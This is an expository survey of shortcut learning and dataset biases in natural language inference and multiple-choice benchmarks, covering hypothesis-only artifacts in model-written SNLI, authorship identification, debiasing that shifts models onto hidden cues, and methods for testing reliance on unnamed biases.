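Each of Proebsting and Poliak's model-written versions of SNLI has, in effect, a single writer. An earlier version of their study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), reports the accuracy of a hypothesis-only BERT classifier for every combination of training and test writer. Random guessing would be about 33% accurate.

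| Writer of the training hypotheses | Tested on people | Tested on Llama 2 70B | Tested on Mistral 7B | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

In the table, training a classifier on a different writer from the one it is tested on lowers accuracy by 7 to 24 points, so part of what each classifier learned was specific to one writer. But accuracy never falls below 51%, so the four writers must share many of their giveaways. Even after a drop of 20 points, the hypotheses still reveal far more than they should, so someone who tested only on a new writer might wrongly think the problem had mostly gone away.

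Some of the giveaway words came from the prompt. The prompt's example of a contradiction has pets sitting on a couch, and Proebsting and Poliak found "sitting" 14,564 times in Mistral's hypotheses, with 83% of those uses in contradictions. The prompt's example of entailment starts with "There", which Mistral used 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailed hypotheses. Human workers saw these examples too, but neither word is among SNLI's strongest giveaways.

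All three models are now old. Newer ones don't automatically solve the problem, as the "may" and "might" in Llama 3.1's financial hypotheses show. A more careful procedure might solve it. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset paper, cites several projects that filtered model-written examples or had people revise them, and concludes that carefully chosen synthetic data can reduce biases.

*Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) describes one such procedure, for a dataset about what people imply. Google's Gemini-Pro started from an implied statement and changed only the words needed to make it explicit, neutral or contradictory. It then paraphrased the resulting hypotheses to remove remaining traces of the label. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses did about as well as such classifiers do on other benchmarks, which the paper cites as a sign of minimal artifacts.

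That is a low bar, given how well such classifiers do on SNLI. The procedure may also leak a label. In the conversational part of the data, Gemini-Pro didn't paraphrase the explicit entailments, because they were simpler and paraphrasing might have changed their meaning. A model that can recognize paraphrased text could therefore identify them by their lack of paraphrasing.

### Recognizing the model behind a text

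The leak would matter only if models can recognize such differences in style, and they are very good at this on longer texts. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model, then tested whether it could identify which model wrote new responses, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

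| Version of the response | Correct model identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Punctuation removed, words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Punctuation removed, letters shuffled | 39.1% |

Shuffling the words in a text barely makes it harder to tell which model wrote it, so word choice alone is enough to identify the model most of the time. Even very common words help, since Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other models. Paraphrasing doesn't hide the source either, so there is reason to doubt that it removes every trace of a label.

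Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that rewriting had a larger effect. Their simpler classifier identified which of eight models had written a response 81% of the time. After they fully paraphrased the responses and removed formatting, punctuation and the first and last words, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It also did much worse on tasks that gave the models little freedom in what to write.

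NLI is probably such a task. About 95% of the responses in that study had more than 50 words, while the model-written hypotheses in Proebsting and Poliak's data average about nine. A single hypothesis contains far less evidence of its source, so that study's percentages don't apply to NLI.

Current models can sometimes identify who wrote a text without any training examples. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but only 20% of texts from eight other companies. It named the exact model 6% of the time.

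In a test on human writers, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the model can't have memorized the answers. But a review's subject matter, as well as its style, can point to its author.

How well the model identified an author depended on how much of that person's writing it had probably seen in pretraining. Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it, and most crowdworkers would be just as unfamiliar. But a model can exploit a worker's habits without the worker's name if it can tell workers apart, which BERT could already do fairly well on CommonsenseQA in 2019.

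## Does a model pushed off one bias move to another?

Debiasing tries to stop a model from using a shortcut so that it learns the task instead. But most datasets contain several shortcuts, and the model could move to another one. This is hard to check on real data because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) therefore tests debiasing methods on datasets built with two planted biases. The methods act against only one of them, the targeted bias. The other is called the hidden bias.

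### Six tasks with two planted cues

In each task, a model reads two sequences and chooses between two labels. Three tasks use lists of ten numbers and three use English sentences.

| Task | What decides the correct label | Targeted bias | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | Which list starts with the larger number | A 1 or a 2 in one of the lists | Lists share their last or second-to-last number |
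| Summing numbers | Which list's first five numbers add up to more | Same | Same |
| Factorization | Whether either list's first five numbers have a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | Same | Same |
| Lexical inference | Whether two words are synonyms or antonyms | "Like" or "love" instead of "hate" | Same or different openings ("What we think", "What we believe") |
| Logical inference | Whether a list of people makes an and/or statement true | "Running" or "cycling" instead of "walking" | Same or different endings ("once more", "once again") |
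| Commonsense inference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "Inside" or "Within" instead of "In" | Same or different openings ("being told", "being narrated") |

The targeted bias is always a particular token and the hidden bias an overlap between the two sequences. Both predict the label in training, although some examples contain neither. To measure how much a model relies on a cue, Ravichander and colleagues make the cues independent of each other and of the correct answer, then count how often the model predicts the label that the cue points to. A score of 0.5 means the cue has no influence, and 1 means the model always follows it.

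Scores between these values can seem milder than they are. If a cue is wrong half the time, a model with a score of *s* follows the cue in at least 2*s* − 1 of the cases where the cue is wrong. With a score of 0.9, the model therefore follows the wrong cue in at least 80% of those cases.

### Where the models went

Ravichander and colleagues fine-tuned BERT normally and with reweighting, product of experts (PoE) and confidence regularization. They knew which examples contained the targeted cue, so they didn't need a weak learner to find suspicious examples.

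Reweighting and PoE worked almost perfectly against that cue, cutting reliance on it from between 0.85 and 0.99 after ordinary training to between 0.47 and 0.50. On summing numbers, for example, reweighting cut it from 0.978 to 0.499. The table shows reliance on the hidden bias, averaged over five runs, and the accuracy of the ordinary and reweighted models on examples with neither cue.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | PoE | Confidence regularization | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reweighting |
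|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Summing numbers | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Factorization | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Lexical inference | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Logical inference | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Commonsense inference | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 50.2% | 51.1% |

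Reliance on the hidden bias rose in all six tasks under reweighting and PoE. On commonsense inference, both methods produced a model that followed the hidden cue every time and still did no better than guessing when the cue was missing. Testing only for the targeted bias would have made this look like a success. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, criticizes the usual evaluations of debiasing for the same reason.

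Confidence regularization is an exception. It lowered reliance on the hidden bias in three tasks, though by only 0.01 on logical inference. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing "consistently" increases this reliance, but their figures support that only for the other two methods. Confidence regularization was also less effective against the targeted bias, leaving a score of 0.683 on commonsense inference.

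They also conclude that models switch more when the task is harder. The results on factorization and commonsense inference fit this, since BERT couldn't learn either. But the switch was just as complete on lexical inference, which they count among the simpler tasks.

The logical inference result is more worrying. The reweighted model got 99.7% of the examples without cues right, so it had evidently learned the task. Yet its score of 0.904 means that the hidden cue misled it in at least 81% of the cases where the cue was wrong. A model can therefore learn a task and still use a shortcut when one is available.

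Deleting the examples that contain the targeted cue doesn't prevent switching either. In another experiment on lexical inference, Ravichander and colleagues gave some training examples the wrong label. As they increased the share of wrong labels, reweighting, PoE and deletion all led to more reliance on the hidden bias, and deletion led to the most.

### More reliance or less competition?

A rise in these scores doesn't necessarily mean the model gives the hidden cue more weight. Alavi analyzes a linear model in which removing one shortcut leaves the relative weights of all the others unchanged. The remaining shortcuts can still have more effect on predictions, because the removed one no longer competes with them.

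Suppose a model adds up three signals, each of which is +1 or −1, and predicts the positive label if the total is above zero:

total = 1 × (real feature) + 4 × (targeted cue) + 2 × (hidden cue).

The targeted cue always determines the prediction, since the other two add up to at most 3. If the signals are independent, the prediction agrees with the hidden cue half the time, for a score of 0.5. Without the targeted cue, the hidden cue always outweighs the real feature, so its score rises to 1, even though its weight is still 2.

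This could explain some of the rise that Ravichander and colleagues found, because their score averages over examples with and without the targeted cue. But reweighting also makes the model learn mostly from examples where the targeted cue is missing or wrong, and in many of these the hidden cue is the easiest way to get the right answer. Comparing the models only on test examples without the targeted cue would help separate the two explanations, but Ravichander and colleagues don't report it.

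Training a classifier to ignore one spurious cue can make it more likely to be misled by another. In one of Alavi's experiments, an image classifier learned to distinguish land birds from water birds using photos in which both the background and a watermark usually matched the label. Training it to ignore the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photos where only the watermark was misleading. Training it to ignore the watermark instead lowered its accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on photos where only the background was misleading. In each case, the ignored cue had been helping the classifier label those photos correctly.

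Even so, removing just one bias improved accuracy on the worst group of photos, from 66.5% to 93.4% when the classifier ignored the background and to 85.8% when it ignored the watermark. Dealing with both biases raised it to 98.2%.

The losses can be much larger when more shortcuts remain. Alavi planted eight shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs and trained a model to ignore four of them. On pictures where only some of the other four were misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points.

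### Without a second shortcut

Ravichander and colleagues also left out the hidden bias, so that the targeted bias was the only planted shortcut. If only shortcuts had kept BERT from learning the tasks, debiasing should now have helped.

Debiasing clearly helped on only one of the six tasks. In finding the greater number, reweighting and product of experts (PoE) each raised accuracy on examples without the cue from 86.7% to about 95%. In summing numbers, PoE lowered that accuracy from 85.3% to 69.8%. Accuracy on factorization and commonsense inference stayed near chance with every method.

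Ravichander and colleagues had suggested, admittedly to be provocative, that these models can learn nothing about complex tasks without shortcuts. The experiment shows only that removing a shortcut doesn't give a model an ability it lacks. When a task is too hard for the model, it can lower its training loss only by using whatever shortcuts remain. The experiment doesn't establish the stronger claim, because the commonsense task had only 2,080 training examples and factorization had 5,000, so more data might have helped.

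### Encoded or used?

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, instead studied debiasing by examining the internal representation from which BERT's final layer makes its prediction. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect a known bias from this representation alone. For example, one probe predicted whether every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise.

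They measured how easily the probe could do this with a score called compression. Imagine sending someone the correct yes-or-no answers for *N* sentence pairs whose representations they already have. Without a probe, each answer takes one bit. With a probe trained on the answers sent so far, later answers take fewer bits if the probe predicts them well. If the total is *L* bits, then

compression = *N* / *L*.

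A compression of 1 means the representations don't help. The overlap probe for MNLI had 18,542 training pairs, so a compression of 3.2 means about 5,800 bits and 4.8 means about 3,900.

The table compares compression with accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs that test the general overlap rule. The reweighting method here is a variant that raises the factor 1 − *p* to a power, which sets the strength of the reweighting.

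| BERT model, MNLI | Compression for overlap | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | not tested |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| PoE with TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Reweighting with TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Every debiasing method improved accuracy on these pairs but also made overlap easier to extract from the representation. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the reweighting, overlap became even easier to extract. Debiasing barely changed how well probes could detect nine general properties of sentences, such as tense, so it hadn't made all information easier to extract.

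Two debiased models on SNLI were exceptions, with slightly lower compression for overlap than the ordinary model (4.1 and 4.2 compared with 4.6). Mendelson and Belinkov also calculated the correlation between robustness and compression for seven combinations of dataset and bias. It was positive in six, between 0.29 and 0.76, and −0.26 for negation on MNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the usual 5% level, so the direct comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning are better evidence.

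A probe shows only that a representation encodes information, meaning that it contains it, not that the model uses it to make predictions, so this result doesn't show that debiasing failed. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for entailment and one for overlap, and the final layer gives the second a weight of zero. A probe could detect overlap perfectly, but changing the second number would never change the prediction. BERT's errors on HANS showed that helpful information can go unused too, since the model apparently encoded which noun was the subject without using this for inference.

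For this reason, Ravichander and colleagues measured predictions instead of using probes. Showing that a model uses a cue requires changing the cue, in the input or the representation, and checking whether the prediction changes.

Word overlap is a necessary feature, which helps explain why probes can still recover it after debiasing. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model has to combine a necessary feature with its context, and that a probe can recover the feature from the combination. For instance, a probe can detect "not" in a representation that encodes "not good". A model that handles overlap correctly still has to compare the words in the two sentences, so it would be strange if debiasing erased all trace of overlap.

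They tested this on their artificial number task by varying how strongly the presence of a 2 correlated with the label. When the label depended on the 2, the 2 remained easy to detect in a small network's representation, even with no correlation. When the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to detect as the correlation weakened. This explains why debiasing leaves a necessary feature readable, but it does not fully explain why debiasing often makes the feature *more* readable. Giving more weight to the exceptions may force the model to represent overlap more precisely, so it can tell when the overlap rule fails.

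Newer work on fine-tuning also distinguishes what a model encodes from what it uses. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method meant to stop fine-tuning from creating new reliance on a factor without deleting the factor itself, which the pretrained model may legitimately need. In one experiment, fine-tuning on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts shifted a model's answers on unrelated political topics to the right. The method more than halved this shift and improved the financial advice.

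### Larger models

No one seems to have directly replicated the six-task experiment in a large language model. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the three English tasks with DeBERTa-large, a newer model than BERT, and report similar behavior. Their chart of these results is hard to interpret, though, because the caption refers to the hidden bias and the labels refer to the targeted one. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how coexisting shortcuts affect each other as a question for future research, and notes that this is harder to study when a shortcut is unknown.

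Debiasing can still improve scores in somewhat larger models. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* pairs examples that share a label, one that a weak learner gets right and one it gets wrong, and blends their representations. This raised the accuracy of T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS. As with earlier gains on these two sets, the model may have moved to another cue.

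The closest recent evidence on side effects concerns social stereotypes. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tried to reduce one kind of bias at a time (race, religion, gender or profession) and measured all four. For each context, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a continuation that matched the stereotype or one that contradicted it. Their methods included adding a prompt instruction, editing some of the model's weights and removing a "bias direction" from its internal representations.

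Chand and colleagues found that these methods sometimes reduced the targeted bias but often made other biases worse or the model less coherent. Only 78 of the 2,123 test examples concerned religion, so one changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points.

Reducing one bias can also reduce others. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), debiasing three small models for gender and race also improved their scores on other biases, including religion and nationality. BERT's overall stereotype score fell from 60.5 to 51.9, where 50 means no preference. TinyBERT's fell from 58.2 to 46.2, so it ended up preferring sentences that contradict stereotypes.

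These studies show that debiasing can have side effects in either direction, but they don't really test switching. In the six-task experiment, the hidden cue was another way to get the training labels right. A religious stereotype can't replace a gender stereotype in this way, because they aren't two ways to solve the same labeled task. If an intervention on one changes the other, the more likely reason is that the model represents them in overlapping ways.

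The experiments with planted cues also don't show what happens as models get larger. Ravichander and colleagues compared ways of training a single model and did not vary its size. A larger model might stop using an obvious cue because it has learned the task, without a debiasing method pushing it toward another cue. In Alavi's linear model, the remaining shortcuts stop causing errors once the real feature outweighs all of them combined, so a model that learns the real feature well enough could ignore them. The hidden cues were also easy to learn, such as a matching phrase in both sentences, so BERT's move to them is little evidence that a larger model would move to a cue as weak as "the man".

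## How can reliance on an unnamed bias be tested?

A challenge set can reveal reliance only on the cues it varies. Suppose two NLI models both score 95% on a challenge set for word overlap, but one also answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping". If no hypothesis in the challenge set contains that word, the scores don't show the difference.

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) found something similar with two real models. They trained one RoBERTa-large model on each of two equally large parts of Quora Question Pairs. The first part was a random sample, and the second left out examples that go against the dataset's usual patterns. On PAWS, the challenge set for word overlap, the models scored 49.6% and 44.5%, respectively. On Quora test pairs that go against the usual patterns, they scored 71.8% and 31.3%.

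Both models classified most PAWS pairs as duplicates. PAWS consists of pairs with nearly the same words, so it doesn't test, for example, how a model handles duplicates that share few words.

### Amplifying the biases

Reif and Schwartz test for reliance on a bias without having to name it. They divide a dataset into "biased" examples, which follow its patterns, and "anti-biased" examples, which go against them. They then train a model only on the biased examples and test it only on the anti-biased ones. They prefer this to balancing the training data because subtle biases survive balancing and are then harder to notice.

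They used RoBERTa-base to pick out the anti-biased examples in three ways:

- Hard-to-learn examples are those for which the model's probability for the correct label, averaged over training, is lowest. This is the confidence measure from Dataset Cartography.
- Partial-input failures are the examples with the lowest confidence when the model sees only the hypothesis, or only the first question of a Quora pair.
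- Minority examples have an unusual label for their group. Reif and Schwartz sorted the training examples into ten clusters by their internal representations and found the most common label in each. An MNLI or Quora example with any other label counts as a minority example. Each test example joins the cluster of its nearest training example.

The four datasets were MNLI, Quora Question Pairs, and two NLI datasets designed to be less biased, ANLI and WANLI. For ANLI, people wrote examples meant to fool a model. For WANLI, a language model imitated difficult MNLI examples, and people revised and labeled the results. The biased part made up 79–87% of each training set.

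The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the anti-biased test examples, in percent. The first number in each cell is the accuracy after training on a random sample, and the second is the accuracy after training on the same number of biased examples.

| Dataset | Hard-to-learn | Partial-input failures | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 59.5 → 51.7 | 79.7 → 68.2 | 71.9 → 50.5 |
| Quora | 57.8 → 49.0 | 78.0 → 60.3 | 71.8 → 31.3 |
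| WANLI | 17.6 → 13.7 | 58.0 → 43.5 | 59.2 → 25.8 |
| ANLI | 15.7 → 5.8 | 34.1 → 16.0 | 44.2 → 12.3 |

Biased training lowered scores on the original test sets by only 1 to 4 points, so those tests would hardly have revealed the problem. Compared with training on all the data, it lowered scores on anti-biased examples by an average of 8.4 points when these were hard-to-learn examples, 16.2 when they were partial-input failures and 32.5 when they were minority examples. DeBERTa-large had similar drops (11.8, 15.4 and 31.1).

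The minority test is especially harsh because, on MNLI and Quora, deleting the minority examples leaves only one label in each training cluster. A model can then fit the training data just by recognizing the cluster. The drop in accuracy may therefore overstate how much a model relies on the shortcut after ordinary training. Putting back 20% of the deleted examples restored about half of the lost accuracy, though even 70% didn't restore all of it.

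Debiasing barely helped either. Combining Utama and colleagues' weak learner with reweighting raised accuracy on the minority examples from 50.5% to 50.7% for MNLI and from 31.3% to 33.1% for Quora. Few or no counterexamples were left for reweighting to emphasize.

The results on HANS are the best sign that the method finds real biases. Training on MNLI without the minority examples lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed pairs from 55.7% to 2.9%, although nobody had specified word overlap as a bias to look for. The clustering algorithm had evidently put many of the exceptions to the overlap rule among the minority examples.

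The minority tests also compare well with hand-made challenge sets in difficulty:

| Training data for RoBERTa-large | MNLI minority | HANS | Quora minority | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.9 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 51.5 |
| Biased examples only | 50.5 | 51.4 | 31.3 | 44.5 |

Almost all the errors on HANS were on non-entailed pairs. On MNLI's minority examples, the model trained on biased data got only 45% to 58% right on each of the three labels, so these examples probably test more than word overlap.

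### Are the test examples just harder?

Examples that go against a dataset's patterns may also be difficult for other reasons. Reif and Schwartz control for this by testing every model on the same examples, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why one model scored 71.9% on MNLI's minority examples and another scored 50.5%. The amount of training data doesn't explain the gap either, because the random sample was as large as the biased part.

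But the deleted training examples may have been difficult too. A model that never trains on double negatives will probably do worse on them, even if it uses no shortcut. The comparison can't distinguish this lack of practice from reliance on a bias. Reif and Schwartz also chose the clustering settings that produced the largest drop on a separate sentiment dataset, so the size of the drops on minority examples partly reflects a search for hard splits.

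Wrong labels are another concern, mainly for the hard-to-learn examples. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used low confidence to flag SNLI examples that might be mislabeled. They then relabeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels, and judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. They had flagged only about 3% of SNLI, while Reif and Schwartz's hard-to-learn examples make up 21% of the MNLI test data, so the share of wrong labels among the hard-to-learn examples is probably lower.

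Random labeling mistakes would lower the scores after both kinds of training, so they wouldn't explain much of the drop. Repeated mistakes could explain more of it, because if workers often mislabeled the same kind of pair, deleting those pairs from the training data might make a model better at the task but lower its score on test pairs with the same mistake. Reif and Schwartz don't report having people relabel the test examples, so it isn't clear how much this matters.

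### What partial-input tests miss

A low score on a partial-input test, such as the hypothesis-only classifier, doesn't prove that a dataset is clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding one code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two together gave away the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
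|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word can go with any of the three labels, so neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only model can use the code. A model given both sentences can get every label right without using the meaning of either.

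Real data contain weaker versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, which is 15% fewer errors. In one example that the hypothesis-only version got wrong, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise ends in "camera". People in SNLI tend to smile at cameras, so the pair is probably a contradiction, but "camera" alone doesn't contradict anything.

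A high score shows only that a shortcut was available. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether one full model uses it. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labeled correctly and rewrote each premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. A second person labeled the new pairs without seeing the intended labels and mostly chose the same ones.

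RoBERTa-base, trained on ordinary SNLI, got 76–90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. The bag-of-words model got 16% overall. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise, but its average of about 73% is well below its 91% on ordinary SNLI. The gap could come from some reliance on the hypothesis or from harder examples.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a cruder version. They replace the premise with one from a random other example, which almost always makes the right answer neutral, and count how often a prediction of entailment or contradiction changes. GPT-3's predictions changed less often when its prompt contained more solved examples, even though its accuracy on ordinary test data rose. A model's accuracy can therefore improve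 while it relies less on part of the input. But a random premise usually has a different subject, so a model could pass just by detecting that the sentences are unrelated.

### Multiple choice without the question

The usual partial-input test for current language models is to show the model only the answer options of a multiple-choice question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question.

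| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to reduce such problems. Without fine-tuning, models prompted with only the options do worse on it than on HellaSwag, so it looked cleaner. Fine-tuning showed that the options still gave away nearly every answer. The weaker test had missed cues that were there, as Feng and colleagues warned can happen. On MMLU-Pro, too, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% with prompting alone.

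A model that picks the right answer from the options alone isn't always using a shallow cue. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four models on three benchmarks without showing them the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did better than always choosing the most common answer. They then had Llama 2 guess the missing question and answer its own guess. Among 43 cases where it picked the right option and the guessed question was answerable, 42% of the guesses had the same meaning as the real question. Working out a question from its options takes some knowledge and reasoning.

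Balepur and colleagues found that larger models tended to score higher when given only the answer options, which could mean that they use more cues in the options or that they are better at guessing the question. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which leaves more evidence of how they choose an answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of 36 model-benchmark combinations when models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. The written steps contained both shortcuts and more sensible strategies.

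Other researchers keep the question and vary access to the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) did this with 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do much better than they did without options. Unlike an options-only test, this provides evidence about the full model. It doesn't identify the cue, though, and some of the improvement could come from eliminating absurd answers, which is a reasonable way to take a multiple-choice test.

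### What would show that larger models switch cues?

None of these tests shows that larger models give up an obvious cue and move to a subtler one because of their size. A study would have to meet four conditions to show that:

1. It compares several sizes of model with the same training data, ideally in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Otherwise, more or different data could explain the change.
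2. Reliance on a named cue falls as the models get larger.
3. Reliance on another cue rises.
4. It measures both kinds of reliance by changing the cue while keeping the task content, and therefore the right answer, the same.

Suppose a small model changes its answer in 30% of cases when researchers add or remove a negation without changing the right label, and in 5% when they add or remove "to" or "for", again without changing the label. If a larger model's rates are 10% and 5%, it relies less on negation and no more on "to" or "for". A larger model with rates of 10% and 15% has switched from negation to those words.

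Comparing shares of errors could hide this difference. If the percentages were error rates for two separate kinds of mistake, "to" and "for" would cause a third of the mistakes made by the larger model that hadn't switched, compared with a seventh of the small model's. The subtle cue would seem more important in the larger model only because the other mistakes had become rarer. Researchers should also measure the second cue on examples without the first, since a strong cue can mask a weaker one.

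*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses the kind of edit that the fourth condition requires. It tests language models that judge where an AI agent made a mistake. It moves a cue within the record of the agent's actions but leaves the mistake in place, so any change in a model's answer comes from the cue.

Reif and Schwartz's study doesn't meet the conditions. Their main results are all for large models, which they tested on different examples instead of edited versions of the same ones. Comparing these results with smaller models' scores wouldn't be enough, because they used RoBERTa-base to select the anti-biased examples. A similar small model might do badly on those examples just because they are difficult for it too, and a larger model that did better would then seem to have overcome a bias.

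The fourth condition also creates a problem for unknown biases, because researchers can't edit a cue they haven't identified. They can instead plant a weak cue in the training data, or use the z-test to find candidate cues and then edit those. They would need to choose the candidates before comparing models of different sizes, because among thousands of words, reliance on a few will seem to rise with model size by chance.

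## Does a larger fine-tuned model rely on weaker correlations?

A cue that points to the correct one of two labels 55% of the time is nearly useless alone, since guessing is right 50% of the time. Ten such cues can be strong evidence together. If they are independent within each label and all ten point the same way, the odds in favor of that label are

(0.55 / 0.45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4,

which is a probability of about 88%.

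All ten agree in only about 0.3% of examples, so ten weak cues don't usually help this much. But the benefit grows with the number of cues. The table shows how often a model would be right if it always went with the majority of the cues, and how often reversing one cue would change its answer. (Odd numbers prevent ties.)

| Cues, each right 55% of the time | Accuracy of the majority | Answers that change if one cue is reversed |
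|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 100% |
| 11 | 63% | 23% |
| 101 | 84% | 5% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.02% |

With 101 independent cues, the model is right 84% of the time without doing the task, yet reversing any one cue changes only about 5% of its answers. A researcher who tested the cues one at a time could conclude that the model hardly uses them. But real cues are rarely independent, so using 101 words as cues would give an accuracy below 84%.

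A small model can add up weak cues. Given only SNLI's hypotheses, the simple fastText classifier comes within three to five points of BERT. A larger model's advantage would have to come mostly from cues that a small model can't detect, such as patterns across the premise and hypothesis. Whether it uses these cues depends partly on how easy they are to use compared with the features that define the task.

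### Features that are easy to use

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call this ease extractability. They measure it by minimum description length (MDL), the bit count behind Mendelson and Belinkov's compression score. The easier a feature is to detect, the fewer bits it takes. The relative extractability of the real feature, compared with a misleading cue, is

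MDL(cue) / MDL(real feature).

A value above 1 means that the real feature is the easier one.

They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of a 2, and the label depended on one of four real features.

| Real feature | MDL of the real feature (thousands of bits) | MDL of the cue (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
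| The first two numbers match | 176 | 0.42 |
| Any two neighboring numbers match | 242 | 0.37 |
| The first and last numbers match | 398 | 0.37 |

At first, each of the 200,000 training examples had either both the cue and the real feature or neither, so the network could use either one. Lovering and colleagues then replaced some examples with counterexamples that had only the cue. When the real feature was the presence of a 1, replacing 0.1% of the data was enough for the network to make no errors. When the real feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the network still relied on the cue even when a large share of the data were counterexamples.

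They found a similar pattern in T5, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an older type of network, which they fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In one of the 20 datasets they made from templates, the real feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the cue was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has the cue but is ungrammatical.

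For each dataset, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model became almost perfect. The easier the real feature was relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was between −0.50 and −0.82, depending on the model. When the real feature was easier than the cue, models used it even if the training data had no counterexamples.

Lovering and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove that extractability causes the difference. They also didn't compare models of different sizes. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a related result for images, where networks sometimes relied on a less predictive feature because it had a simpler relationship to the label. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that the pattern also holds for training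 by reward.

Pretraining can make the real features easier to use. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on data that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. RoBERTa learned to prefer the grammatical rule, but only after a lot of pretraining.

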